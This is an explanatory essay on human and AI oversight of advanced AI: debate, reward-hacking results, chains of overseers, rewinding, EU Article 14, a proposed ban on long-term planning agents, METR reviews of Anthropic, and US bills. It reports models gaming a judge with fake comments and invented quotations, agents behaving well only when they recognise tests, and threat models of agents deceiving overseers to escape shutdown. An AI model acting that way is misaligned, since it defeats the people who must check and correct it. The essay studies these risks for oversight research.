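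People also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read an AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to colour what followed. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right, though none of the four had a clear effect on its own. The study included manipulated debates only if they had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average debate may be less misleading. But a system trained to win could discover better tricks.

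### AI models as judges

People cannot judge all the answers a model gives during training, so developers would need AI models to do most of the judging. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help.

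*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation. It tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model judging the stronger one's solution. Debate improved on consultancy for three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised its objections instead of checking them. One independent critique gave almost all of the benefit, so an overseer may not need a full debate.

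Weaker judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the accuracy of the weakest judges by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did about 3% worse.

### Training a model through debate

Debate may be more useful in training than in judging single answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit mistakes in how it is scored instead of doing the task, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the share of favourable verdicts was the reward.

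Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own. About 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and rewards kept rising while accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received whatever share of the reward the proposer lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap:

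(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two extra points because developers cannot tell when to stop training where nobody has the true answers. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because without a limit it won almost every debate by writing at length. When they weakened the judge, the critic learned to invent quotations. A rebuttal from the proposer helped the judge, although the proposer also started writing in capital letters and making accusations. Mathematics has definite answers, so debate may work less well for research plans, where the experts in *TASTE* often had only their opinions to go on.

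In *weak-to-strong training*, which uses no opponent, developers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and hope that it learns the task without copying all the mistakes. In a 2023 experiment at OpenAI, Collin Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, the resulting model usually performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, much better than its teacher but below what GPT-4 could achieve. The method can improve a model on average, but it gives an overseer no way to check a particular answer. A strong model could also learn to predict what its teacher will say, including the mistakes.

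### Chains of overseers

Developers could use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work. Language models played four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist a stronger opponent. The estimates are for an opponent 400 points above the first overseer on the Elo scale of general ability. In an ordinary contest, the weaker side would win with a probability of

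1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) ≈ 9%

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

The estimates already assume the best number of steps in the chain. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 51% of the time. Debate did best because stronger models made better judges but were no more persuasive as debaters. That may not hold for newer models, or for systems trained to win debates. Some of the games were artificial. Many of the planted flaws would be obvious to a person, and Engels and colleagues assumed that the two debaters would not work together to deceive the judge.

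### Questioning a system that cannot remember

If both debaters support the same falsehood, the judge hears no dispute. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows that, for some kinds of computation, an untrusted system can prove its answer without an opponent, though the judge has to do more work than in a debate. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces that work by letting the judge save the system's exact state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The system does not remember the first question, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit its first.

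The system first works out a complete list of its answers and calculations, in a code that makes any inconsistency show up in many places. The judge asks for a few pieces of the list, rewinding the system each time, and compares some of the answers with the original data.

The method covers only *robust* conclusions, which stay the same when a small share of the answers change. If a system claims that at least 256 of the 1,024 records show a violation and the true number is 199, at least 57 of its answers must be false. A judge who checked 53 random answers against the records would have about a 95% chance of finding a false one. The claim that exactly 312 records show a violation is not robust, because a single false answer could be enough to support it.

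In a small test, an image classifier took the place of human judgement. The judge consulted it about 76 times, whereas repeating the largest computation in full would have taken 67 million consultations. The guarantee fails if the system can keep notes anywhere the judge does not rewind. Many agents now save plans to files or share a database, and the judge would have to rewind those too.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

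A judge can reach the right verdict and still form a false impression. Suppose a company has broken the law and the proposer has to show examples. The proposer could take them all from one department. Every example would be genuine, but the judge might wrongly blame that department for the whole problem.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse this with a mathematical model. A debater can slant each statement so slightly that it still wins, while the statements together convey something about another matter. The amount conveyed is proportional to the number of rounds and to the square of the slant, so a debater who slants statements a tenth as much needs a hundred times as many rounds to convey the same amount. Holland and colleagues propose that the critic look for a consistent slant across many rounds, which limits the problem but does not remove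 it. They did not test how much such slants mislead people.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think the advantage AI systems have over people more likely lies in facts about the world that the systems have learned and people have not. Debate theorists usually assume instead that the systems are ahead because they can compute more.

If so, splitting a claim into small pieces may not help. A debate about whether a retinal photograph shows a man's eye might end with one patch of the optic disc, and an eye doctor still couldn't tell the patient's sex from it. Someone would have to compare the model's predictions with patients' records, as Poplin and colleagues did.

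Lechner and colleagues also prove that cooperating debaters can learn some problems after a fixed number of mistakes, but opposed debaters can never learn them. Wrong verdicts can also greatly increase the number of mistakes. For some problems on which the best learner would make only *d* mistakes, *k* wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes that grows with *d* × *k*. These are worst cases, and real problems may be easier.

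### Dividing the judging among specialists

An answer may also draw on more fields than any one person knows. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the fact that specialists can often rule something out. A cardiologist may not know what illness a patient has but still be sure that it is not heart disease.

For each multiple-choice question, the method picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that field whether it is right. When the specialist says no, the researchers record whether the AI system had avoided that option. If there are *K* options and the system avoids the rejected one in a share *q* of these cases, its estimated accuracy is

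A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and a *q* of 90%, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option the specialist rejected, so if 10% of answers match a rejected option, about 30% are wrong. At that accuracy, the researchers need almost four times as many rejections as full answers for an equally precise estimate.

The result is an average, so a hospital can learn from it how often the system is right but not whether it is right about the next patient. The method also needs a fixed list of options and specialists who are reliable in their own fields. It would be hard to apply to a plan for a dam, where the engineer and the fishery expert might each approve their own part and both miss a problem in how the parts interact.

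### Use by AI companies

No leading laboratory is known to use debate or rewinding to train or approve the models it releases, though a company could do so without announcing it. Kenton and colleagues describe a research experiment, and Anthropic described a research protocol for debate in 2023. Elasky and colleagues report that training for work that is hard to verify still relies largely on ratings from people or AI judges.

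The closest known step towards using debate in production is a simpler method, in which one model critiques another's answers. In 2024 OpenAI said it was starting to give such critiques to the people who rate its models' answers. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Arcadia Alignment expects laboratories to adopt methods like debate as tasks become too hard for people to supervise directly. The group worries that, where people cannot easily check an answer, models will learn to persuade faster than they learn to be right.

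## Laws and rules on human oversight of AI

Lawmakers have so far let companies decide whether to use debate or any similar method. The European Union has gone furthest in specifying what an overseer must be able to do. Its 2024 AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or help run a power grid. Article 14 covers human oversight.

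### What Article 14 requires

The article mainly binds the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must build some safeguards into the system where technically feasible, and can leave others to the deployer, such as the bank or hospital that uses the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

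The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text as of 27 July 2026, lists what the system must enable these people to do. The table applies the list to a hypothetical hospital that detects disease with a network like the one Banerjee and colleagues trained on X-rays. Their network could identify a patient's race, but nobody could find the cue it used.

| The overseer must be able to | Could a radiologist do this? |
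|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Partly. Test results show how often it is right, but not which patients it will get wrong |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Yes, though awareness may not prevent it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Yes, if this means knowing what a score of 80% implies. No, if it means knowing the reason for the score |
| Disregard or reverse the output | Yes, but often without good grounds for choosing when |
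| Stop the system safely | Yes |

The hospital could probably comply, because the article does not require anyone to follow the reasoning behind a particular output, and the whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

The power to overrule is less useful than it seems if the overseer cannot tell when to use it. Suppose the network is right about 95 patients in 100 and the radiologist about 90, and both are wrong about the same two. They disagree about 11 patients, and the network is right about eight of those. A radiologist who overruled the network at every disagreement would make ten mistakes, compared with five for one who never overruled it. Overruling it only in the three disagreements where it was wrong would cut the mistakes to two. To pick those three, the radiologist needs some idea of why the network gave its answer, or a fact that the network lacked, such as an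 old operation that left a scar.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. They do not need to know how the system found the match, because they can compare the faces themselves. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this rule, and a false match could lead these authorities to detain the wrong person.

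None of this applies yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before many of the high-risk rules were due to start. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly meant to give companies technical standards before they have to meet the requirements. Those standards will matter a great deal because the article does not define "effectively".

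The Act also leaves out systems used only for military purposes, such as Maven, and those built solely for scientific research. Article 55, part of the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, requires the makers of the most capable ones to test them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and to reduce serious risks. It does not require them to explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

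### Whether people can do what the article expects

In 2022, Ben Green, a technology policy researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require of them. He also argued that the policies can do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable and letting its makers and users avoid blame. The flight-simulator experiment on automation bias supports his conclusion. The students usually followed the computer's wrong advice even when it contradicted gauges they knew to be reliable, so making overseers "aware" of the problem is a weak remedy.

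Defenders of Article 14 can reply that its first duty falls on the maker, who has to build a product whose output a person can check. Writing in a manual that somebody will check each output is not enough. Human oversight is also only one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which must separately be accurate, keep logs and come with instructions. Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain despite those other requirements.

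This is a good defence of the stop button and the monitoring tools, which engineers know how to build. It is less persuasive about interpretation, because nobody knows how to identify the cue the X-ray network uses, and a provider could say that a tool for doing so is not technically feasible. A standard based on results could avoid that argument, for instance by requiring overseers to catch a fixed share of errors planted by a tester. If they failed, the system would be unfit for sale, regardless of the claims in its manual.

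### A ban on agents that nobody can test safely

Article 14 assumes that people can find out enough about a system to oversee it. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) doubt this for sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*, meaning systems that choose whichever plan they predict will best serve a goal over a long period. They propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents. The group includes the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

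The argument is that a sufficiently capable agent that learns from rewards may see that it could secure more reward by taking control of the reward itself than by doing its task. People might stop it, so it would have a reason to deceive them or take away their power to intervene. The same holds for other long-term goals, since an agent that is switched off will usually not achieve them.

A test that gave such an agent a real chance to escape human control would be dangerous. If the test gives it no real chance, a capable agent may realise this and behave well until it has one, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do outside the test.

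The problem can be serious even if the agent fails to recognise some tests. As with the dam plans, 299 successes in a row would normally rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred. Suppose an agent recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only about 15 of the 299 results would then be informative, which is enough to rule out only failure rates above about 18%. The testers would need almost 6,000 tests to reach the original standard, and they could not calculate that number without knowing the 95% figure.

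Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments control the resources needed to build these agents and require developers to report on them. Building a dangerous agent would be prohibited, so nobody would have to understand its plans or test its behaviour.

It would be hard to say which agents the ban covers. METR's time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how far ahead a system plans. A developer could also chain together many agents that each work for a day and pass on their notes, and the chain might pursue a goal for years.

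Another objection is that tests can give partial evidence. Developers can study weaker versions of an agent, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or offer it a fake chance to escape that it mistakes for a real one. These methods give some evidence about today's models, but they would give less about an agent that is much better at recognising a fake, the kind Cohen and colleagues have in mind.

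Limits on computing power also weaken as methods improve. If developers needed half as much computing each year to reach the same ability, then after five years a model just within the limit could do what had required 32 times as much computing at the start. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, and the rule would then cover more and more ordinary companies. A ban would also give up whatever good these agents could do, and one country's ban would not stop developers elsewhere. These drawbacks are easier to accept if one failure could be irreversible, which is the case the proposal was written for.

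### An outside review of Anthropic's models

Short of a ban, outsiders can examine a developer's argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, meaning that a model has aims its developers did not want. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour in a way Anthropic does not know about. The report concedes that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

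Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

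Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

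One general reason to put more weight on limited capability is that a model that cannot carry out a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims. Testers can also measure skills fairly directly, although a model might hide some of them. Aims are much harder to measure, because a model with good aims can give the same results as one that recognises the test. But limited capability stops being a reason for confidence as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

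Outside readers can also catch simpler mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Access has since improved. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, as well as company computers and office space. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing in Japanese, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analyses. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR may disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depend on what is missing. The reviewers judge evidence about the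 models as a whole and do not have to understand any particular plan a model produces.

### Voluntary deadlines and three bills in the United States

Reviews of this kind are still voluntary at the federal level in the United States. In September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

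The companies agreed that by the end of December each would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each board will aim to meet by then to review compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways". This requirement concerns behaviour, so a company could meet it without knowing why a model does what it does.

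Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though her own firm sells such audits and could gain from stricter rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more fundamental objection that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model with good scores may have learned to game the tests, and AI auditors have no record as reliable as the bank statements accountants use to check a company's books.

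The White House is considering making the accord law, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Members of Congress have put forward three proposals of their own, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has passed, and Transformer mentions no requirement in any of them to understand a system's plans.

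| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Must anyone understand a system's plan? | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 | Only the system's abilities and limits, and how to read its output | People who can overrule or stop it |
| Ban on capable long-term planning agents | Academic proposal | No | Control of the resources to build them |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No | Internal controls and an outside auditor |
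| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Bill | None reported | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Bill | None reported | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | None reported | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability |

The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, time horizons would grow 32-fold in that period.

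National rules also have little effect on developers in other countries. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His call is not binding and does not specify whether the overseers would have to understand a system's plans or only test its behaviour.

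### Explanations, tests, liability and limits

A law could require an explanation before anyone acts on an AI system's conclusion. Article 86 of the EU Act is a mild version of this. It gives people a right to learn what part a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them, and the main elements of those decisions. Explanations work well for ideas like Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's, which any doctor could follow and then test. However, a strict requirement would have kept DeepMind's hurricane model out of use, because its developers cannot fully explain why it is accurate. It would also favour systems that produce convincing explanations, whether or not these match how the system reached its answer. Comprehension audits would avoid some of these problems by questioning the people responsible.

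Tests suit the hurricane model because its forecasts can soon be checked. Most of the American proposals also rely on tests. A regulator that tests a model before release learns how it behaves on the test tasks, but may learn very little about a single large plan that the model proposes a year later.

Under liability, the regulator does not have to understand the system. The maker pays for the harm, so it has a reason to use everything it knows about the risk. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $50 million but carries a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a company that had to pay for all of it would hold the model back. But a company worth only $2 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $20 million and the release looks profitable. Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring insurance for the full amount, if any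 insurer would sell it. No payment makes up for a catastrophe that kills the victims or destroys the courts, and after a smaller one the victims may be unable to prove that the model caused it.

Limits on what a system may do are useful when neither an explanation nor a test is available. A bank can let an agent make payments without understanding its strategy if the bank caps the total amount the agent can move. A cap on each payment is not enough, because an agent restricted to $10,000 per payment could still move $10 million in a thousand payments. For a dam, the equivalent might be to let the agent design and advise but not control the floodgates. This limits the harm the agent can do directly, but also makes it less useful. It does not help the people who must decide whether to build the dam on the agent's advice, because they would carry out the plan themselves.
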